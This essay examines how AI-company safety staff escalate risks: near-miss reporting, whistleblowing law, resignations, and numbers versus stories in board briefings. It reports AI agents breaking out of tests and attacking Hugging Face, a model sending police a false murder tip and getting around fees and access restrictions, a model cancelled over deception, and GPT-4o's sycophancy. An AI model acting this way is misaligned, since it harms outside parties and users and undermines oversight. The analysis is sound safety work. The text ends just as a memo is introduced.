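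The break-in led OpenAI, within weeks, to pause reinforcement learning on the models it intended to release next and move staff to security and safety. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. If responders now receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also writing clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Astra's test results, which arrived in the same weeks, explain some of the caution, but the new escalation rules directly address the failures of May to July.

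The monitoring rule is the best evidence for having a proposal ready. OpenAI already had software that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most of its employees' coding agents, but not on the tests in question. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. After the incident, the company could extend this software instead of inventing a new tool. It was still being cautious in late September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

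### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure probably prompted other companies to look for similar cases. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed break-ins by their own models in the following weeks. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records, found three break-ins, and published them on 30 July. The search missed some records, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, that came to light in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

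All four break-ins happened because an outside partner had mistakenly connected a test to the internet. Anthropic paused some training, and reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic also built an automatic check that stops a model's attempt to break out of a test and alerts a person, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes.

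Milder cases took longer to find. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police had not noticed the tip either, because their website had marked it as spam.

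Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed this kind of behaviour on 9 October, along with three other kinds, such as getting around a fee or an access restriction. Some cases involved government websites. Anthropic judged that the real-world effects were minimal, but it still cut off live internet access in all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. A company can make a disruptive change even after an event that did little harm. It helped that this event followed ten weeks of worse news, because by then Anthropic's leaders had little reason to treat another case as a fluke.

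### When the first disaster may be the last

Advocates of preparing for an incident argue that smaller failures usually come before catastrophic ones, and that leaders can learn from the smaller ones if someone reports them. Their main example is aviation. But preparing for an incident is a poor plan if the incident is human extinction, or an epidemic that kills millions before leadership can respond.

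In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others report mistakes in confidence. NASA runs it and removes names from the reports, so the aviation regulator doesn't learn who filed them. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

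Airlines still learn from only some of their near misses. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) analysed American airlines' records from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines became safer after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses with an obvious danger, but not after near misses that carried no clear warning of serious harm. A false tip in a spam folder is a near miss of this kind, and so was the note that one agent left for another in May.

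AI has the beginnings of a reporting scheme. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so many near misses don't qualify in this category. The 15 days also start at discovery, so the deadline would not have shortened the 72 days Anthropic took to notice the Philadelphia tip. Public databases depend on what companies disclose. The OECD entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists three affected organisations because Anthropic had not yet announced the fourth case. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

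In a simple model, the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how often a company recognises near misses and acts on them. Suppose a weakness keeps causing dangerous events until the company fixes it, and each event has a 10% chance of being a catastrophe and is otherwise a near miss. If the company recognises every near miss and fixes the weakness at once, the chance that the weakness ever causes a catastrophe is 10%, because only the first event can do it. If the company acts on half of its near misses, the chance rises to 18%, and if it acts on one in five, to 36%. OpenAI passed up three opportunities in the weeks before the break-in, which is closer to acting on one in five than to acting on every one.

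Better reporting can bring the 36% down towards 10% but no lower, and for some dangers the limit is much higher. If a model accesses a website it wasn't meant to, that leaves records the company can search. But if someone gets a little help with a biological weapon, fails and gives up, they may leave nothing that looks like a near miss, so the company's first clear evidence could be a successful attack.

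For dangers that do give warning, leaders can decide beforehand what the company will do after a near miss. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, responders can pause a test without first persuading an executive that a strange alert matters. Soon after an incident, a safety lead could ask the board for similar rules, such as an automatic halt to a whole class of tests whenever an agent reaches an outside system.

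## The case for going outside the company

A board can understand a danger and still decide that reducing it would require too great a sacrifice. People who favour outside pressure think this is the usual situation at AI companies, so they expect little from better briefings, estimates or exercises. They want safety staff to make it harder for leaders to do nothing, by telling regulators, journalists or the public what those leaders already know.

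In the misuse example, stronger safeguards cost $50 million a year and prevent $200 million a year in expected harm, most of it to people outside the company. If the company expects to pay for 10% of the harm, the safeguards save it only $20 million, and a chief executive who looks only at costs will turn them down. Now suppose there is a 20% chance each year that someone reveals this decision, and that fines, lawsuits and lost customers would then cost the company $200 million. Going without the safeguards would cost an average of $60 million a year, $10 million more than installing them.

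But outside pressure can also make a company more secretive instead of safer. The company could also spend $5 million on restricting who sees the test results. If that halves the chance of exposure, going without safeguards costs only $45 million, and secrecy becomes the cheapest choice.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Leaders take complaints more seriously from people who might leave. If leaving is too easy, though, the people who care most go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

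An internal petition lets employees object from inside the company, with some threat that they will quit. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. The petition led Google to decide not to renew the contract and to promise not to build AI for weapons, but Google dropped that promise in February 2025.

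A protected disclosure is voice addressed to someone with legal power over the company, usually a regulator, and the law limits how the employer can retaliate. A public resignation combines exit and voice. Hirschman pointed out that people who leave an organisation that harms the public still have to live with the harm, so they have a reason to keep fighting it from outside.

AI employees have also tried petitions. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called for tools to slow down automated AI development. Nolan says such worries were part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer. But the letter's effect is hard to isolate, because both companies were also dealing with break-ins by their own models. Any effect was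 also limited, since OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August.

### What Twitter's board saw

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by Mudge, became Twitter's head of security in November 2020, a few months after teenagers hijacked the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and other public figures. Twitter fired him in January 2022. That July he sent a long disclosure to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The Washington Post and CNN reported on it in August.

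Zatko claimed that about half of Twitter's employees had access to sensitive systems, that about half of its servers ran outdated software, and that executives had kept the board from learning this. By his account, they told him to present his first findings orally instead of in writing, made him choose data that suggested progress, and had a consulting firm's report edited without his knowledge. He objected in particular to a December 2021 presentation to the board's risk committee. It showed that nearly all employee computers had security software, but not that the software was finding serious problems on roughly a third of them. Zatko complained internally in early January that the presentation might have been fraudulent, and lost his job about two weeks later.

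He had the formal access that security chiefs ask for, since he reported to the chief executive and presented to directors. But if his account is right, the executives controlled what he presented.

Parag Agrawal, the chief executive, said that Twitter had fired Zatko for poor performance and that his story was full of inaccuracies. In June 2022 Twitter had agreed to pay Zatko about $7 million over lost compensation, which doesn't show that either side was right. Zatko testified before a Senate committee in September. Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying Twitter, added the allegations to his legal arguments, but he bought the company in October and dissolved the board. Two weeks later Twitter's chief information security officer, privacy chief and compliance chief all resigned. Zatko got the attention of three agencies and the Senate, but it is hard to identify any improvement in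 Twitter's security that resulted.

Some better evidence comes from accounting. Jaron Wilde (2017) found that after employees filed whistleblower complaints about financial misconduct, American companies misreported less than similar companies for at least two years. But auditors and regulators can check accounts against clear rules, and few such rules exist for the safety of an AI model.

### Personal liability for security chiefs

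A security chief who keeps quiet about a breach now risks a criminal conviction as well as a job, as the case of Joe Sullivan at Uber shows. In November 2016, ten days after Sullivan testified to the Federal Trade Commission about a previous breach, hackers told Uber that they had taken data on 57 million riders and drivers. His team paid them $100,000 through a programme for rewarding people who report flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

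The jury convicted Sullivan of hiding a breach at Uber. He had told Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, about the breach, but prosecutors did not charge Kalanick. A security chief could reasonably conclude that telling the chief executive about a problem won't protect them if the company then hides it from the government.

In July 2023, the SEC adopted rules that required public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Companies also had to describe every year how their boards oversee cyber risk. The four days run from the company's decision, not from the break-in, so executives have some leeway over timing, although the rules forbid unreasonable delay.

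That October the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Tim Brown. Russian spies had hidden malicious code in a SolarWinds update that about 18,000 customers installed. The SEC alleged that the company's website praised its security while Brown and his colleagues were describing serious weaknesses to each other. Brown had written in an internal presentation that the company's critical assets were "in a very vulnerable state". A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but let the fraud claim about the website proceed. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest, and it can't bring the same claims again.

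Brown's presentation is the kind of frank warning that a board should want, but the SEC used it as evidence against him. Security chiefs could learn from this to make sure the company's public claims match what they say internally, but they could also learn to write less down.

Surveys suggest that liability has made security chiefs uneasy. In a 2024 survey of 400 American and British technology decision-makers by the security company BlackFog, 70% said that stories of personal liability had worsened their opinion of the security chief's job. About a third thought security chiefs would face trouble inside the company if they reported failings and prosecution if they didn't. In a 2025 survey by Splunk, which also sells security software, 21% of security chiefs said they had been pressured not to report a compliance problem, and 59% said they would become whistleblowers if their company ignored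 its obligations. The 21% is probably more informative than the 59%, because people overestimate their own courage in surveys. The most likely effect of liability is that security chiefs take more care over statements to outsiders and involve lawyers earlier. The surveys did not measure what security chiefs tell their boards, so it is still unknown whether directors hear more bad news as a result.

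AI companies now have a similar problem. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" before its agents attacked Hugging Face. No court has tested this allegation yet, but it resembles the timeline of missed signals that OpenAI itself published. Other companies may publish less after their own incidents.

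### The right to warn

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous. The letter argued that confidentiality agreements kept staff from discussing risks with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it covers illegal conduct and many of the risks involved none.

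The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also wanted protection for employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline. Its main concession had come a few weeks before the letter, after Vox revealed in May that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it had never taken anyone's shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, had refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

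OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and California law later required an anonymous internal channel. The letter probably contributed to both, though others were campaigning for the same things. It is less clear that critics inside OpenAI had an easier time. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that there had been a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of human-level AI.

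### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so he was never on a safety team. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his announcement. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that many executives hide in public how frightened they are. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while those at Anthropic had, but believed they must win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly.

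Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that Coxon expected pressure to race would lead Anthropic to cut corners, though he had not seen it compromise safety and did not accuse it of particular wrongdoing. He left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, which makes it harder to dismiss him as a publicity seeker. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

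*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Anthropic gave no official response in the first days. But Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November, but outsiders can't tell whether Coxon's resignation influenced that decision.

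Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon, and used his exit differently. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he was moving to METR, the evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He doubts that governments will restrain AI while outsiders cannot see what the companies are building. An employee who moves to an outside evaluator keeps some contact with the companies, as long as they keep giving the evaluator access.

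David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned with a more specific criticism of how the company manages risk. He published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarises his argument that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens safeguards when problems emerge, whereas advanced AI needs the kind of care taken in nuclear power and aviation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable.

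OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It could point to GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it had cancelled a few days earlier. Robinson might reply that staff caught the problem with that model only because it showed up in tests. No public evidence links any change at OpenAI to his essay.

Five days later Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped invent modern deep learning, urged others to follow. Bengio (2026) argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted he had once talked himself out of worrying about his own research. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and he invited readers to join efforts like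 it. He would therefore benefit if they took his advice. It is not known how many did.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety staff. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relays the newspaper's report that they had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said only that they had mishandled sensitive information.

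The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). He says a manager told him he lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work, had asked IT to remove it, and says she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. Balesni worked on keeping AI models easy to monitor. According to the researchers' joint letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and had support from board members and executives.

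The fired researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others, and published it on 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they denied leaking to the press and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors. OpenAI replied that it had found a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. An internal memo agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not publicly said which rules it accuses them of breaking, and no outside reviewer is known to have checked either account.

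A company has to be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, and OpenAI may have good evidence of misuse but be unable to publish it. However, colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke can't tell how to avoid breaking it, so their safest course is to talk less to outsiders.

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, The Decoder reported. Aschenbrenner later said he had angered executives by sending board members a memo about weak security, and that the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

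### What the law protects

Employees who warn outsiders have more legal protection than they did in 2024, but how much depends heavily on where they work and whom they tell.

| | California (SB 53) | European Union | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the law protects | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Mostly employees who report breaches of particular laws, such as fraud at listed companies |
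| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Breaches of the law in question |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | The company, a national authority or the EU's AI Office | Agencies such as the SEC and, under some laws, a manager or Congress |
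| Telling the press | No protection | Protection under certain conditions | Generally no protection |

SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Each month, the company must tell the person who made a report what it is doing about it. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. This gives safety staff a route to the board that no manager can legally block, but it may be slow. Astra went from its first alarming test results to release in about four weeks, so a warning sent through the channel could reach directors after the launch.

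Coxon would probably not have qualified for protection, because his job was to make models more capable. SB 53 also does not cover disclosures to a private evaluator such as METR, although the 2024 letter asked for a channel to an independent organisation. Even if Korbak's account is entirely right, the law might not help him. If a covered employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

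EU whistleblower law has applied to the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool. Employees can go to the authorities without first raising the concern inside the company. The law also protects employees who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, normally within three months, or if the employees have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. But the danger must come from a breach of the rules, and a researcher dismissed by an American company in San Francisco probably could not rely on European employment law.

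The largest gap is in US federal law, which as of December 2026 does not protect an AI company's employee who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap, but Congress has not passed it. Employees can sometimes do what Zatko did and report that the company lied to investors about a danger. That is easier at Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, than at OpenAI, which is still private. But it forces the employee to argue about what shareholders knew, when the real concern is whether people might die.

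### The case for staying

Insiders see test results months before anyone else, and some of them can stop a launch by refusing to approve it. Bengio concedes that they have far more information and resources than the public. Once they leave, their knowledge goes out of date within a few months, and confidentiality agreements limit how much they can use. Robinson can't insist on a caveat in OpenAI's next safety report, though he can still explain how the company writes one.

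Departures also change who is left. Suppose 8 members of a safety team of 20 think the company is moving far too fast. If 5 of them resign, the share who think so falls from 40% to 20%, and the next safety lead will probably come from the 15 who remain. Kokotajlo estimated in 2024 that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months. People who leave can also make the race between AI companies worse. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and started a company they hoped would be more careful, and OpenAI now has a competitor that gives it a reason to hurry.

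Disclosure also reduces trust within the company. OpenAI defended the three dismissals by saying that its staff have to be able to trust each other to do their work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Executives who expect staff to leak their emails to the press will write fewer of them and show drafts to fewer people. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case as a reason to give outside auditors less access.

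Internal reporting can work when companies take it seriously. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied internal hotlines at American public companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. This is probably because employees use a hotline more when managers respond to reports, so the hotline itself may explain only part of the difference.

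Hirschman thought officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside Lyndon Johnson's administration would have had more influence if they had been willing to resign. They mostly kept their jobs, and their colleagues came to know what they would say at meetings, listened politely and carried on. A safety lead who objects to every launch and never leaves could end up in the same position.

Hubinger is trying a middle course by publicly criticising his employer's prospects while still working there. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, did the same in September and wrote that more senior employees worry more. This approach lets them keep their access and speak to the public, but only as long as the company tolerates it. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had also posted about safety or called for a slower pace that month. OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to speaking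 out.

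## Do leaders act on numbers or on stories?

A safety lead's warning usually starts as a few pages in the papers for a board meeting. Advocates of quantified risk would fill those pages with probabilities and losses, while advocates of scenarios would describe one way the harm could happen.

Suppose two boards read the same scenario, but one is told its yearly chance is 2% and the other is told 20%. If leaders act on numbers, the second board should spend far more on prevention. If they act on stories, the two boards will spend about the same, and a better-written scenario will raise spending even when the probability stays at 2%. Nobody is known to have run this test on company directors, so the evidence has to come from experiments on other people and from what companies say about their own decisions.

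### Experiments on persuasion

In a typical experiment, some people read a message backed by statistics, others read the same message backed by one person's story, and both groups say how far they agree with it. In 1997 Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss combined 16 such experiments, with 1,836 participants, and found that statistics were slightly more persuasive. Allen, Bruflat and colleagues (2000), in *Testing the Persuasiveness of Evidence*, gave the average effect as a correlation of 0.074. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the same experiments and got 0.044, which is roughly what you would see if 52% of the people who read statistics came to agree, compared with 48% of those who read a story.

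The true average difference between stories and statistics could easily be zero, and it is little help in predicting any one case. On the same conversion, the plausible range for a new experiment runs from 65% against 35% in favour of stories to 69% against 31% in favour of statistics. O'Keefe and Hoeken found similar inconsistency in nearly all of the 30 writing choices they examined, such as whether to use humour. Only two could be relied on to work in the same direction. One was giving readers more evidence, and the other was a sales trick that confuses people before restating the request, which is unsuitable for a safety lead addressing a board.

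A safety lead can use statistics and a story together. Allen and colleagues had 1,270 students read messages with statistics, a story, both or neither, on topics such as women's use of cosmetics. Messages with both had the highest average agreement score, 17.91, against 17.58 for statistics alone and 17.32 for a story alone. These gaps are tiny compared with the typical variation in individual scores, about 5 points. The researchers tested whether the four averages fell in the predicted order, but didn't test each gap separately.

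Later reviews examined when statistics persuade more than stories, and when the reverse is true. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (Zebregs and colleagues, 2015) found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers and found that stories are more persuasive when people are emotionally engaged, for example because a threat is severe or affects them personally, while statistics are more persuasive when the threat is mild or falls on others.

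An AI catastrophe would be severe, which favours using stories to persuade directors, but it would mostly harm people they have never met, which favours statistics. How close the danger feels may decide which works better. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus, in *How the persuasiveness of statistical evidence compared to personal testimonials*, found that statistics do relatively better when an issue feels distant, and stories when it feels close. On this evidence, statistics are the better opening for a director who thinks the danger is remote.

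Raising the stakes doesn't reliably make people more careful with evidence. In *Involved but Inaccurate*, Freling, Saini and Yang (2014) asked 293 people to choose car insurance for a long trip abroad. One policy had better customer ratings, while a colleague's experience favoured the other. When the choice mattered more, people relied less on the colleague's story, but those who also felt personally vulnerable relied on it more.

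Boards often decide weeks after they first read about a risk, so what they remember matters. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) found that statistics moved beliefs more than stories at first, but that 73% of their effect disappeared within a day, compared with 32% for stories. If a statistic moves a director's estimate by 20 percentage points and a story moves it by 12, the next day about 5 points of the statistic's effect remain and about 8 of the story's. A safety lead who wants a figure to influence the decision should show it to the directors again when they vote.

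People also hold on to stories they should discard. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) had 1,500 people guess how many analysts had rated each of four imaginary companies well, after reading one analyst's opinion of each. For two of the four, they then learned that the opinion was about a different company and so was irrelevant. An opinion without a story still moved their guesses by about 1 percentage point, and an opinion with a story moved them by 4.2. About a third of the extra effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them. Rewriting the stories in neutral language eliminated the extra effect. A director who reads a frightening scenario may therefore stay frightened after learning that one of its premises was wrong.

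Very few of the people in these experiments were executives, but *Stories vs Statistics* (Wainberg, 2018) tested managers and others with business experience. They were given both statistics and an anecdote for an investment decision, and they neglected the statistics in favour of the anecdote. A decision aid that encouraged them to weigh the evidence scientifically reduced the problem. So business experience doesn't stop people from favouring an anecdote over statistics, although we can't tell from one experiment how large the effect would be in a boardroom.

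Elected officials are probably closer to directors than students are, since they also read briefs and vote on many subjects. In *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024) gave 331 American local officials one of four briefs about using zoning rules to reduce obesity. No format did best overall, but only 32% of those who read the story-based brief thought it gave a strong reason to act, compared with 59% of those who read the ordinary one. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* describes an earlier trial by Brownson and colleagues, in which policymakers were about equally likely to say they would use a data-driven brief and a story-driven one. Only about 4% of the officials Dodson and colleagues invited finished the survey, and the others may read briefs quite differently.

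### What security chiefs report

Few surveys measure whether a risk estimate changed a decision. Gartner, a research firm that sells advice to security chiefs, reported in 2023 that 62% of organisations using cyber risk quantification had seen soft benefits, such as more credibility. Only 36% had seen concrete results, such as lower risk, money saved or a decision influenced. That is disappointing for a method meant to improve decisions, but nobody has published a comparable figure for heat maps or tabletop exercises, which might do worse.

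Most boards have seldom been given such numbers. In a survey of about 4,000 executives published in 2024 by PwC, which sells help with this kind of measurement, only 15% said their organisations measured the financial impact of cyber risk to a significant extent. Trend Micro, a security software vendor, surveyed 2,600 people responsible for cybersecurity in the same year. Of these, 79% had felt pressure from the boardroom to play down the severity of risks, and 46% said they had gained credibility when they could measure the business value of their work.

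The gain in credibility is plausible, since *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* reports that using numbers rather than stories helps a speaker seem competent. But Allen and colleagues found no difference in how credible their writers seemed. The security surveys also rely mostly on people who prepare or commission the numbers, and these people may not know why directors voted as they did.

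### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to trust good metrics or its testers' unease. It was about to update GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, with several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change rewarded the model in training for the kinds of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the model from flattering people. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

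OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Expert testers held long conversations with the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for it.

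OpenAI considered withholding the update on the testers' impressions alone but launched it because the trial users had responded well. It later called the launch "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The updated product had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

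OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with deception, hallucination, reliability or personality, even if it could not measure them perfectly and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even small updates.

The executives chose the numbers over human judgement, but advocates of quantified risk could fairly object that nobody had estimated a risk. The numbers measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery. The testers had no story either. If one of them had shown executives a conversation in which the model encouraged a user to do something dangerous, the executives might have decided differently. The metrics also supported the decision that suited the business, so the episode can't show whether executives would have trusted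 equally good numbers in favour of a delay.

OpenAI has kept part of its promise. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published sycophancy test results, and that October it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over deception, which was on the 2025 list, so bad behaviour can now stop a launch. But tests had revealed that problem. The harder part of the promise is to stop a launch when testers are uneasy even though the metrics look good. OpenAI has not announced doing this, though it may have done so privately.

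### When experts' numbers are far apart

Directors who ask for a probability of human extinction will get very different answers from different experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether discussion would narrow such gaps. It recruited superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and specialists in dangers such as AI and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants made forecasts alone, then debated them with others of their own type, and finally joined mixed groups and forecast again. Most spent dozens of hours on it, and the organisers rewarded accuracy on some questions.

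The superforecasters and AI specialists still disagreed at the end. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%, about eight times as high.

Whether this gap matters depends on the decision. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' figure is a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000 to everyone alive, and the specialists' is about 1 in 2,600. British nuclear regulators set the limit at 1 in 10,000, so the specialists' figure would be unacceptable by their standard. The superforecasters' figure falls between unacceptable and broadly acceptable, where an operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Neither estimate would justify doing nothing, although the risk comes from the whole AI industry and no single company could remove it.

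Surveys give a safety lead even more figures to choose from. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' average estimate of extinction risk within 100 years was 14.4%. The median was only 5%, because a minority gave very high estimates that raised the average. The report also lists individual estimates as high as 99.9%. It gives the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives it as about 50%.

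Some of these differences come from people answering different questions. Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, appears in the first list at 46%. In 2023 he gave that figure as the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and 20% as the chance that most humans die in that period. A director who heard "46%" without the definition could easily think it was the chance that most humans die.

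Knowledge of the arguments may explain some of the rest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about safety may make people more worried, or worried people may read more about it. Either way, a chief executive who consults only capable engineers could get a low estimate from people who have hardly considered the question.

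With figures this far apart, executives can find a respectable source for almost any decision. Giving a high estimate doesn't commit them to much either. *The Economics of p(doom)* noted in March 2025 that several heads of AI companies had given estimates of about 10–25% and kept building AI. A safety lead will probably get further with estimates of narrower dangers that use the company's own test results. In a survey by Dodson and colleagues, 92% of local officials said data about their own area was important when they chose what to work on.

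### A one-page memo

The memo below combines the misuse example with the scenario about the five suspicious accounts. It adds one assumption, that each week's delay to the launch costs $3 million in sales.

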